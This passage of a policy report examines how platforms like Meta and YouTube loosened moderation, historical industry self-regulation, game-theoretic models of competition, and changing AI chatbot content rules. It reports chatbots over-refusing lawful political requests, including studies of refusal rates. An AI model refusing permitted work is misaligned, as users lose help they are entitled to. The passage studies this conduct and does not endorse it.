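YouTube loosened its rules gradually. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. In December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos they considered in the public interest even if up to half of the content broke its rules. The *New York Times*, which revealed the change in June 2025, reported that the previous limit had been a quarter. In September 2025 YouTube told Congress that creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules that had since expired could apply to return.

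The effect on what viewers see is unclear. YouTube removed about 193,000 videos for hateful or abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22 percent more than a year earlier, so it had not abandoned the rule. But removals can rise because people upload more such videos or because software catches more of them, and the count does not cover the videos that YouTube left up.

Meta, Facebook's owner, announced all its changes on 7 January 2025. It ended fact-checking in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write and rate corrections. It limited automatic detection mainly to illegal content and severe violations, and would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It also began recommending more political posts and narrowed its rule on hate. CNN (2025) reported that the new rule allowed people to argue that some military,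 police and teaching jobs should be closed to one gender, and no longer prohibited statements that a protected group does not or should not exist.

The main measure in Meta's own reports is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Of the figures below for violent and graphic content on Facebook, the first two come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and the rest from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

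| Quarter | Share of views |
|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, though the looser rules may not be the cause. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of the jump that summer to changes in how the company's reviewers labelled samples, and Meta blamed the 2026 increase on real-world events. Most other categories stayed stable.

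Meta also told journalists that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" (AFP's *Watchdog*, 2026). But prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so an insult that Meta banned in 2024 and allowed in 2025 would not count toward the 2025 figure, even if more people saw it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also studied Grok's images, avoided this problem by applying the same definitions before and after the change. It collected almost eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, and used two OpenAI models to classify them. It reported in June 2026 that abusive comments had tripled and threats had quadrupled. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts and reports that total comments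 rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The increases were much smaller as a share of all comments.

| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Total | 24,400 | 77,500 | 11.1 | 13.8 |

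The abusive share of comments rose by about a quarter, while the share that was harassment did not change. Threats and hate became about 70 percent more common. The models were only about 79 percent accurate, and the second period coincided with the start of Trump's new term, when politics became more heated. The number of threats matters more to a politician receiving them than their share of comments. Meta probably increased that number by recommending more political posts, which was a separate decision from removing less content.

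UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) is weaker evidence. It reports a survey in which advocacy groups asked 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people, about their experiences after the changes. The groups surveyed users only afterwards, so any comparison depends on users' memories of what the platforms were like before, and the groups had already opposed the new rules.

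### Were the old rules too strict?

Defenders of the retreat argue, with good examples, that the platforms had been removing too much, often by mistake and sometimes under political pressure. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a decision that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, soon called wrong. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, then reversed itself as scientists and the US government took a possible laboratory leak more seriously. Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about the pandemic, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not objecting more.

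Mistakes were common in ordinary enforcement too. When it announced its changes, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. EFF (2025), a civil liberties group that is no ally of the Trump administration, welcomed Meta's admission and noted reports that the company had wrongly restricted LGBTQ content. Tonneau and colleagues found that every automatic system they tested either missed many hateful tweets or flagged many that were merely rude. Such errors also affect the people the rules are supposed to protect, for example when they quote an insult to condemn it.

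Meta says it makes fewer mistakes under its new approach. It reported that US errors had fallen by half within months, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75 percent. But according to Ynet, the number of items Meta removed automatically also fell by half in six months, from 35 million to 17.2 million. Removing half as much would roughly halve the mistakes even if Meta's judgement had not improved. The share of removals that were correct is a better measure. By mid-2026 it was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, only slightly better than the 80 to 90 percent implied by Meta's earlier estimate.

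The defenders are therefore right that the old system made many errors. But dropping rules was not necessarily the best remedy, because a company could also reduce errors by employing more people to check what its software flags. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets and moderators reviewed the worst ones first. They found that the number of moderators Twitter reported having could have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80 percent of that exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue.

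### Which rules survived?

The retreat was selective, and the following table shows how the main rules stood in 2026.

| Subject | What happened to the rule | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | All the large platforms kept it | Criminal law, app stores, almost universal public opinion |
| Copyright | All kept it | A 1998 US law that protects platforms from damages only if they remove infringing material on request |
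| Spam and scams | All kept it | Users and advertisers, who dislike both |
| Nudity | Meta and YouTube kept it; X formally allowed adult content in 2024 | Advertisers and app stores |
| Hate speech | Meta and X narrowed it | Some advertisers; criminal law in parts of Europe |
| False claims about elections and COVID-19 | YouTube and X dropped much of it; Meta ended US fact-checking | Some advertisers; European regulators |

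The law explains the first two. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material they find, although federal law does not require them to search for it. Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports to the American clearing house for such material in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 2 million the quarter before. X said it suspended 12.4 million accounts under its child exploitation rules in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022, even though it had dismissed much of its staff.

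Platforms kept their spam rules without a comparable legal threat. Spam makes a platform unpleasant to use, and removing it offends no political party. Musk campaigned against bots while promising freer speech. Meta's nudity rules also go well beyond the law, and the company has enforced them more thoroughly since 2025. This reduced nudity on Facebook from about 0.1 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent by mid-2026.

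Breaking any of the surviving rules would harm the platform, whether in court, in an app store or through lost customers, and no powerful group wants them gone. Rules on hate and misinformation lacked both protections in the United States. Advertisers had put some pressure on platforms to keep them, but their influence was shrinking, and many Republicans regarded the rules as censorship of their side. Meta still kept the parts of these rules closest to physical danger. From 2026 it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, and Antifa, a left-wing movement, only when the post also signalled a threat.

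Companies can keep a rule but enforce it badly. CCDH pointed to *New York Times* reporting that child abuse material continued to spread on X despite Musk's promises. The clearing house that receives Meta's reports criticised them in March 2026, and Meta (2026) disputed the criticism in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley. Money can also weaken enforcement against scams, which users dislike, because scammers pay for advertisements. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, but Reuters reported that November on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

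### What European and British law changed

Outside the United States, some voluntary rules had become legal duties by the time the companies retreated. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Platforms must let users report illegal content, explain their removals and hear appeals. The largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including to elections. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The act does not require platforms to delete lawful falsehoods or insults, so it protects procedures more firmly than it protects any particular rule on lawful speech.

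Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with illegal content since March 2025, and to protect children from some lawful but harmful content since July 2025. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would also have made large platforms state how they dealt with lawful content harmful to adults, but the government removed those duties in late 2022 after critics called them a threat to free speech. British law therefore left companies free to loosen, for adults, the same kinds of rules they were loosening in America.

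The laws seem to have slowed the retreat in Europe. Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, and in June 2026 AFP was still checking posts for it in the EU and elsewhere. Meta also still rejects advertisements that fact-checkers have rated false, according to the advertising standards it reported under the EU's disinformation code. The law is probably not the whole reason, because Meta also kept the programme in Asia and Latin America, where the EU's act does not apply. X left the disinformation code in May 2023, when the code was still voluntary.

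A legal duty has little effect if nobody enforces it. Germany's NetzDG covered German tweets when Tonneau and colleagues drew their sample, yet the researchers found no clear link between the language a hateful tweet was written in and its chance of removal, though their test could have missed a modest effect. The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not hate speech or falsehoods.

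### Why did the companies retreat?

Musk's beliefs best explain why Twitter loosened its rules. He had promised looser rules before he bought the company and began to deliver them within a month, even though a Democrat was president and advertisers were leaving. Cost mattered too, since the purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt. That explains the layoffs, but not why Musk restored banned accounts or drove away the advertisers who provided most of the company's revenue.

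Neither explanation works as well for Meta. Zuckerberg controlled the company both when it expanded its rules and when it cut them, and he had defended free expression in a 2019 speech, so his beliefs alone cannot explain the timing. Meta could also afford moderation, having earned $62 billion in profit in 2024. It expects more capable AI to reduce the need for human reviewers, which would make review cheaper and the rules easier to keep.

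Politics fits Meta's timing much better. The company changed its rules two months after Trump won the election and less than two weeks before he took office. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had "pushed to censor more and more". *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that he named "recent elections" as a catalyst. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the incoming administration as defenders of free expression, according to a transcript published by Media Matters, a liberal group. Trump, who had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, said that the changes were "probably" a response to his threats. He had an interest in taking the credit, but Meta's executives also pointed to politics.

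YouTube relaxed its election rule in June 2023, under President Biden, so politics cannot explain everything. But Republicans already controlled the House of Representatives and were investigating how platforms had worked with the government. American companies had once moderated partly to avoid new laws. Now politicians were threatening them for moderating too much, so avoiding trouble with the government had become a reason to have fewer rules.

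Competition seems to have mattered least. Meta was not losing users to X, and people who disliked X's looser rules moved to Bluesky, Mastodon and Meta's own Threads. X influenced Meta mainly by showing that a large platform could cut its rules and stay in business, although with losses that few other owners would have accepted.

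## When does competition wear down voluntary restraint?

AI firms may face more competitive pressure than Meta did. People who leave Facebook leave their friends behind, but a user whose chatbot refuses a request can paste the same request into a rival chatbot within a minute. Whether the rival's maker gains by granting the request depends on how many customers it wins and what it loses by having a looser rule.

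### A two-firm example

In an example with invented numbers, two AI firms sell similar chatbots, and both refuse some kind of lawful content. Each earns 100 a year while both restrict. A firm that drops the restriction takes 15 from a rival that keeps it, but bears an expected cost *c* in lawsuits, lost partners and bad press. If both drop it, neither takes anything from the other, and each bears *c*. The table gives one firm's earnings.

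| | Rival restricts | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restricts | 100 | 85 |
| Firm loosens, *c* = 10 | 105 | 90 |
| Firm loosens, *c* = 20 | 95 | 80 |

A firm earns more by loosening when *c* is below 15, the amount that a looser firm can take from a stricter rival. When *c* is 10, for example, loosening earns a firm 105 instead of 100 if its rival restricts, and 90 instead of 85 if its rival loosens. Both firms therefore loosen and earn 90 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had restricted. When *c* is 20, a firm earns more by restricting, whatever its rival does.

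Firms rarely face the same cost. Suppose that *c* is 5 for a newcomer and 20 for an incumbent. The newcomer loosens its restrictions because it can earn 110 instead of 100. The incumbent then earns only 85, but it keeps its restrictions because it would earn 80 if it loosened them too. One firm can stay permissive and the other restrictive for years. The incumbent loosens only if the newcomer can take more from it. If the newcomer could take 25, the incumbent would earn 75 by keeping its restrictions and 80 by loosening them.

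### What the example leaves out

Some customers prefer a restricted product. The auction site eBay earned a fee on every sale, including fraudulent ones, yet in 1999 it introduced harsher penalties for cheats and easier access to insurance. Fraud complaints fell from 30 to 25 per million listings, as Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie report in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021). A chatbot's maker is in a similar position if business customers would leave over an obscene answer. If loosening restrictions wins 15 from a rival but drives away customers worth 8, the net gain is 7, and a firm with a *c* of 10 will keep its restrictions.

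A scandal can also hurt firms that had no part in it. Suppose that each firm that loosens takes a further 8 from its rival, because the public blames all chatbots. With a *c* of 10, a firm still gains 5 by loosening, since the extra damage falls on its rival. Both firms loosen as before, but each now ends up with 82. Their shared reputation makes restraint more valuable to the industry but gives neither firm more reason to practice it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies the same problem in real industries, where firms often share the damage when some of them fail to restrain themselves.

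Managers also have to guess *c*. Suppose loosening restrictions carries a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit that costs 200. For a rich firm, the expected cost is 20. A newcomer with 50 in assets cannot pay more than 50, so its expected cost is 5. This is one reason newcomers take risks that incumbents avoid. Managers also revise their guesses when another firm loosens its restrictions first, as X did before Meta.

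### A code without penalties

American chemical companies tried to protect their shared reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed chemical companies in general. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studies environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

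In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most US chemicals, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 practices. But the codes set no targets for pollution, each firm graded its own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories had been reporting their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so they could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, added up each factory's releases,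 and compared the total with what they would expect from a factory of that size in the same branch of the industry.

Members started out dirtier than other firms and did not catch up. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. In some statistical tests members improved more slowly, in others there was no clear difference, and none showed that membership helped. The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study covered only toxic releases, so the programme may have done better on accidents or workers' safety.

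King and Lenox suggest that a dirty firm could join, gain respectability and do little, because outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one. They contrast this with the nuclear power industry, which set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A government regulator backed that body, which twice passed its criticisms on to the regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

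The chemical association later replaced its codes and required outside checks of a new security programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes use outside threats to discipline members and often have third parties check compliance. The White House commitments on AI had neither feature, as firms reported on themselves and faced no set penalty for failing.

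### How Hollywood enforced its Code

Hollywood's restraint lasted longer because the studios found a way to punish anyone who broke the rules. Several American cities and states censored films in the early twentieth century, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that they could. The studios founded a trade association in 1922, largely to prevent more censorship, but film producers mostly dismissed its guidelines as bad for business. The Production Code of 1930, which limited sex, crime and irreverence, was at first little more effective.

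That changed in 1934, when Catholic groups threatened to boycott films. The association opened an office to approve scripts and finished films, with fines of $25,000 for violations. By 1945 the office oversaw 95 percent of American films, according to Cusumano and colleagues. Between 1934 and 1940, the number of films that New York's censors wanted to cut or ban fell by 70 percent.

The studios' cinemas probably mattered more than the fines. The five largest studios controlled about 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in big cities and agreed not to show unapproved films there. A producer who ignored the Code therefore had few good places to show the film. In the two-firm example, this is equivalent to raising *c* far above what a looser film could earn.

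The studios began to lose this power in 1948, when the Supreme Court decided an antitrust case that led them to sell their cinemas. The new owners could book what they liked, including franker European films, and they needed customers because television was keeping people at home. In 1953 United Artists, a distributor without cinemas of its own, released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without approval and made a profit. In 1955 it did the same with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, and the following year the association relaxed its ban on films about drugs. In 1968 the association replaced the Code with age ratings.

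Court rulings also weakened the Code. The Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films in 1952 and struck down New York's censorship law in 1965, which left little official censorship for the Code to prevent. Because these rulings overlapped with competition, their effects can't be separated. But the first company to defy the Code successfully had no cinemas to protect, which fits the two-firm example.

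Age ratings have lasted much longer than the Code did, partly because they let studios sell sex and violence to adults. But an industry can keep its system of restraint while allowing more and more within it, as has happened with film ratings. Films rated PG-13, which admits children of any age, earned almost half of American box office revenue between 1995 and 2020, so studios have a strong reason to fit as much as they can into that rating. Cusumano and colleagues cite a study that found more gun violence in PG-13 films than in R-rated ones, which children can see only with an adult.

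### Game ratings and the shops

Video game makers went through a similar conflict within a few years. In 1993 Nintendo insisted on removing the blood from its version of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. Its rival Sega let players restore the blood with a code and sold more copies. Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel the next year.

American senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to impose ratings if the industry did not create its own. In 1994 game companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates games by age. At first, a game's maker paid $500 and sent in a tape of the most graphic scenes. The board can now fine a company up to $1 million for submitting misleading material. Almost every game sold in American shops has a rating.

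No federal law requires shops to follow the ratings. The FTC tested whether shops complied by sending in children aged 13 to 16 without their parents.

| What the children tried to buy | Succeeded, results of 2000 | Succeeded, results of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Games rated for ages 17 and over | 85% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 46% | 24% |
| Music with a warning about explicit content | 85% | 47% |

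The big chains had their own reasons to cooperate. A supermarket loses little by refusing to sell a teenager one game, but could lose much more from a news story about the sale. In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the ESRB changed its rating to Adults Only, and major chains stopped selling it. The main console makers also barred games with that rating from their machines, so a developer who wanted a large audience had to stay within the limits.

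The threat of a law helped start this system, but shops kept enforcing it after the threat faded. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children, which made similar laws unlikely to survive. In the FTC's tests, 13 percent of the children were able to buy a restricted game two months before the ruling, and the figure was the same in 2013.

### What made restraint last

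Cusumano and colleagues compared these cases with others, from airline booking systems to social media. They conclude that firms restrain themselves when the threat of regulation is credible and the cost of restraint is manageable. Groups of similar firms often did better than single firms, since a firm risks less by restraining itself if its rivals accept the same limits. Because they chose a small number of cases themselves, their comparison can suggest these conditions but not prove them.

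One of their examples, cigarette advertising, fits poorly. They count the curbs on it as a success for self-regulation, but by their own account the industry's guidelines had little effect, and the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The advertisements disappeared from American television in 1971 because Congress banned them.

American distillers promised in 1936 not to advertise spirits on the radio, and they later extended the promise to television. They kept it for decades, but brewers and winemakers, who competed for the same drinkers, went on advertising. In 1996 the distiller Seagram broke the ban, and within months the distillers' association dropped it.

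| Programme | Who could punish a firm that broke the rules? | Could rivals easily sell outside it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Its association, which never expelled anyone | Yes | Members improved no faster than others |
| Production Code, 1934–48 | The studios, through their cinemas | No | Nearly all American films complied |
| Production Code, 1948–68 | The association, without the cinemas | Yes | Distributors defied it, and the association dropped it |
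| Spirits advertising, 1936–96 | Nobody | Yes, brewers and winemakers advertised | It ended soon after one firm left |
| Game ratings, since 1994 | The ratings board, shops and console makers | Not on consoles or in big chains | Still in use |

Voluntary restraint lasted when whoever enforced it lost little by doing so and few firms could reach customers without going through them. It also helped if the rules left firms something to sell. Game makers could still sell violence to adults, whereas Hollywood's Production Code kept it from adults too.

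AI firms meet some of these conditions. Only a few companies make the leading chatbots, and outsiders can test them with a list of prompts, which is easier than measuring a factory's pollution. App stores and business customers can enforce restraint, but only for the products they handle. The firms have no shared content code with penalties, and antitrust law would make one risky. American broadcasters gave up their television code in the early 1980s after the Justice Department sued over its limits on advertising. The FTC's recent action against advertising agencies that shared content standards suggests the risk remains.

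### Does a less responsible rival always fill the gap?

Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a Senate subcommittee that voluntary self-regulation was a myth, because whenever one technology company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one fills the gap. Harris gave the example of Facebook, a former employer, which in 2018 began showing users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the viral videos, and Facebook later copied the format to win back users.

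The example only partly supports the argument. Facebook did reverse itself under competition, but TikTok was also very good at choosing videos for each user and might have grown as fast if Facebook had changed nothing. Facebook had also cut back on something that huge numbers of people enjoyed. A company that bans content few customers want risks losing far fewer customers to a rival.

Harris also noted that most heads of the largest AI companies were asking for regulation, and concluded that they did not trust even themselves. The two-firm example suggests a more charitable explanation. When *c* is 10, both firms loosen and each earns 90. A law that raised *c* to 20 for both would let each earn 100. Firms could therefore sincerely want a rule they would not follow on their own, though large firms may also like rules that burden smaller rivals.

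Soon after ChatGPT's release, competition led Google to shorten its safety review of AI products, but the company did not abandon its limits on what its chatbot could say. In December 2022, according to a *New York Times* article attached to Harris's testimony, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives who reviewed product safety that AI approvals would now move through a "green lane". Their slides covered what they still needed "in order to fast-track approvals", but also included a plan to curb stereotypes and hate speech in the chatbot's answers.

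Research on AI races is a better guide to safety testing than to content restrictions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Armstrong and colleagues (2016) as showing that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Months of testing can delay a release, so a firm in a race is tempted to skip it. A filter for sexual content takes less time. Its main drawback is that the firm can lose customers who want such content, even if it is ahead in the race.

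Some race models do predict restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that fear a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. When neither firm is ahead, they pause if their technology is only slightly beyond what is safe and race if it is far beyond. A chatbot's racist joke does not threaten the whole industry in this way, so fear of a shared disaster gives firms little reason to prevent such jokes.

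In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe one, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

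The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that players copied each other. In the two fullest versions of that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of a player making one next by more than 80 percent. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker than the title implies, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. A laboratory game cannot show how companies behave, but the copying suggests that one firm's looser rules might influence other firms even if it takes few of their customers.

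### Reasons to expect restraint to hold

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then working at OpenAI, accepted that competition could lead AI firms to neglect safety, but argued that firms could often avoid this. They pointed out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet do not race to sell dangerous pills. The most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products too costly.

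They also analysed the role of trust. In the original two-firm example, trust makes no difference, because a firm gains or loses the same amount by loosening whatever its rival does. That changes if the public is harsher on a firm that loosens alone. Suppose that such a firm bears a cost of 18, but each bears only 10 if both loosen. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will restrict. A firm should then restrict if

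100*p* + 85(1 − *p*) > 97*p* + 90(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 0.625. Two firms that are confident of each other will both restrict and earn 100. Two that are doubtful will both loosen and earn 90, even though their costs and customers are the same. Askell and colleagues conclude that firms can protect restraint by being open about what they do and intend, so that rivals trust them more.

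Firms that compete for years can also retaliate against a rival that loosens by loosening too. When *c* is 10, a firm that loosens earns an extra 5 until its rival follows, and then earns 10 less than before for as long as both stay loose. This threat may deter an equal, but it will not deter the newcomer with a *c* of 5. The incumbent has a *c* of 20 and would only hurt itself by following, so the newcomer has no reason to believe it will.

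Not all restraint is worth keeping. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a failure to cooperate, but one that benefits customers. A firm that offers erotic fiction to adults may likewise be giving customers what they want without harming anyone. The phrase "race to the bottom" fits competition to offer content that hurts someone else, such as fake nudes of real people.

Restraint might also last if businesses will pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers. Toxic answers and bad advice cost the agencies money, so an agency with fewer of them has lower costs and can take business from the others. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's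 profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of a safer model.

This result depends on assumptions that do not hold for every chatbot. An obscene answer embarrasses a travel agency, but it may be what the customers of a companion app are paying for. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which rules out over-refusal. The result is theoretical and would be hard to test with sales figures. Anthropic, for example, sells largely to businesses and advertises its caution, but its models are also popular with programmers, so we cannot tell from its sales how much customers value restraint.

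Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that competition among chatbots, and between them and other sources of information, can reduce the risks from hateful, biased and false output, though it does less to protect privacy and copyright. This is plausible for content that users dislike, since someone who catches a chatbot inventing facts can switch to another. It is less plausible when a user wants hateful or false text to send to somebody else, because the victim is not the chatbot's customer and cannot respond by switching.

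### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models strengthen the pessimists' case. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the files anonymously has no app store account or business customers to lose, and is hard to sue. In the two-firm example, that person's *c* is close to zero. An agreement among companies would not bind people like this.

Open models can also make a firm doubt that its restrictions are worthwhile. Managers who ban propaganda because it is harmful may wonder what the ban achieves if people can generate the same propaganda at home. But refusing can still prevent some harm, even when a determined user has an alternative, because the alternative may be less convenient. Open image models could already make sexualised fakes, yet the number on X surged once Grok made them easy to request.

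In one respect, open models may make restraint easier to keep. The people who most want forbidden content may already have left, as some AI Dungeon players did when they moved to NovelAI. A firm that loosened its rules would then win fewer customers, so the 15 in the example would shrink. Businesses that want a restricted chatbot may also prefer to pay a supplier to filter and monitor it, since anyone who downloads a model must do that work themselves. Customers are more likely to stay divided in this way while open models are harder to use or less capable than closed ones. If open models catch up, a restrictive firm could also lose ordinary customers.

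## Which AI content restrictions have been loosened since 2022, and which tightened?

Since 2022, AI firms have loosened their restrictions on controversial opinion and military work, but tightened those on weapons, suicide and children. OpenAI also announced a major loosening on sexual content, then shelved it. Competition alone would have left the leading chatbots refusing very little by now, because people who dislike refusals have been able to turn to open-weight models since 2022 and to Grok since 2023.

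### Politics and controversial opinion

OpenAI's 2021 guidelines banned political content in general. In March 2023 the company narrowed the ban to campaigning and lobbying, such as producing campaign material in bulk or aiming it at particular groups. OpenAI still banned hateful content, and chatbots often refused lawful requests that were even loosely related to it.

In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) measured these refusals in six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as that transgender women should not play in women's tournaments or that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. They also asked for Facebook posts for and against each claim. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, and they generally argued one side of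 a question but not the other.

The think tank that published the study, The Future of Free Speech, repeated the tests a year later. The refusal rate had fallen from more than 40 percent of 268 prompts to about 25 percent, according to a text published by FIRE, an American free speech group. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but it does not prove that firms had changed their rules. A newer model may be better at recognising that asking for arguments is not the same as endorsing them. The prompts also covered only a few subjects, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama called their evidence anecdotal. The think tank later tested eight models with a different set of 64 prompts, so those results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

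OpenAI changed its written rules in February 2025. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had first appeared in May 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and declared that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model did not cause significant harm. A model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for a bomb, but it should answer politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. OpenAI also said that the new version was meant to cover every reason for which its models should refuse a request, which made a refusal for any other reason an error.

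The revision came about three weeks after President Trump took office, and some commentators suspected that OpenAI wanted to please him. OpenAI denied this and said it had long believed in giving users more control. The timing fits a political motive, but the pressure to refuse less had begun a year earlier, when people were ridiculing Gemini's images and Claude's needless refusals. xAI was already marketing Grok as the chatbot that would answer questions other chatbots refused.

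In July 2025 the government joined in when Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorted AI. The order covers only government purchases, so a firm could in theory keep a separate model for federal customers, but training one model that satisfies everybody is cheaper. Also in July, Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

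The order cannot have caused the fall in refusals. The repeat tests in The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) had ended by April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order. Competition, including the wish not to look prudish beside a rival, is a better explanation. Politics probably made firms keener to advertise the change and gave them a reason not to reverse it.

Soon after the order, Anthropic loosened its usage policy, which had prohibited all campaign and lobbying content. From September 2025 it prohibited only uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters individually. Anthropic said users had complained that the old rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. OpenAI, by contrast, still banned political campaigning in its October 2025 policy. Customers could discuss politics frankly with ChatGPT but could not, under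 the contract, use it to run a campaign. Google was slower than either company to loosen its restrictions. In March 2025 Gemini still declined many basic political questions, although the election Google had given as its reason had ended months earlier.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and the model may take a side if someone asks it to. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

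The reorganisation changed the content rules less than the new layout suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give the model little help with hard cases. No rival or politician had demanded the reorganisation, so OpenAI's own explanation is the most plausible.

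Chatbots are more willing to criticise some governments than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive ones. The board suggests that the models may be spreading some governments' censorship without anyone intending it. This would matter most to exiles and foreign journalists, who use the same models but live beyond the reach of those laws. The board did not compare results over time, so its figures do not show whether the gap is growing.

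### Sex

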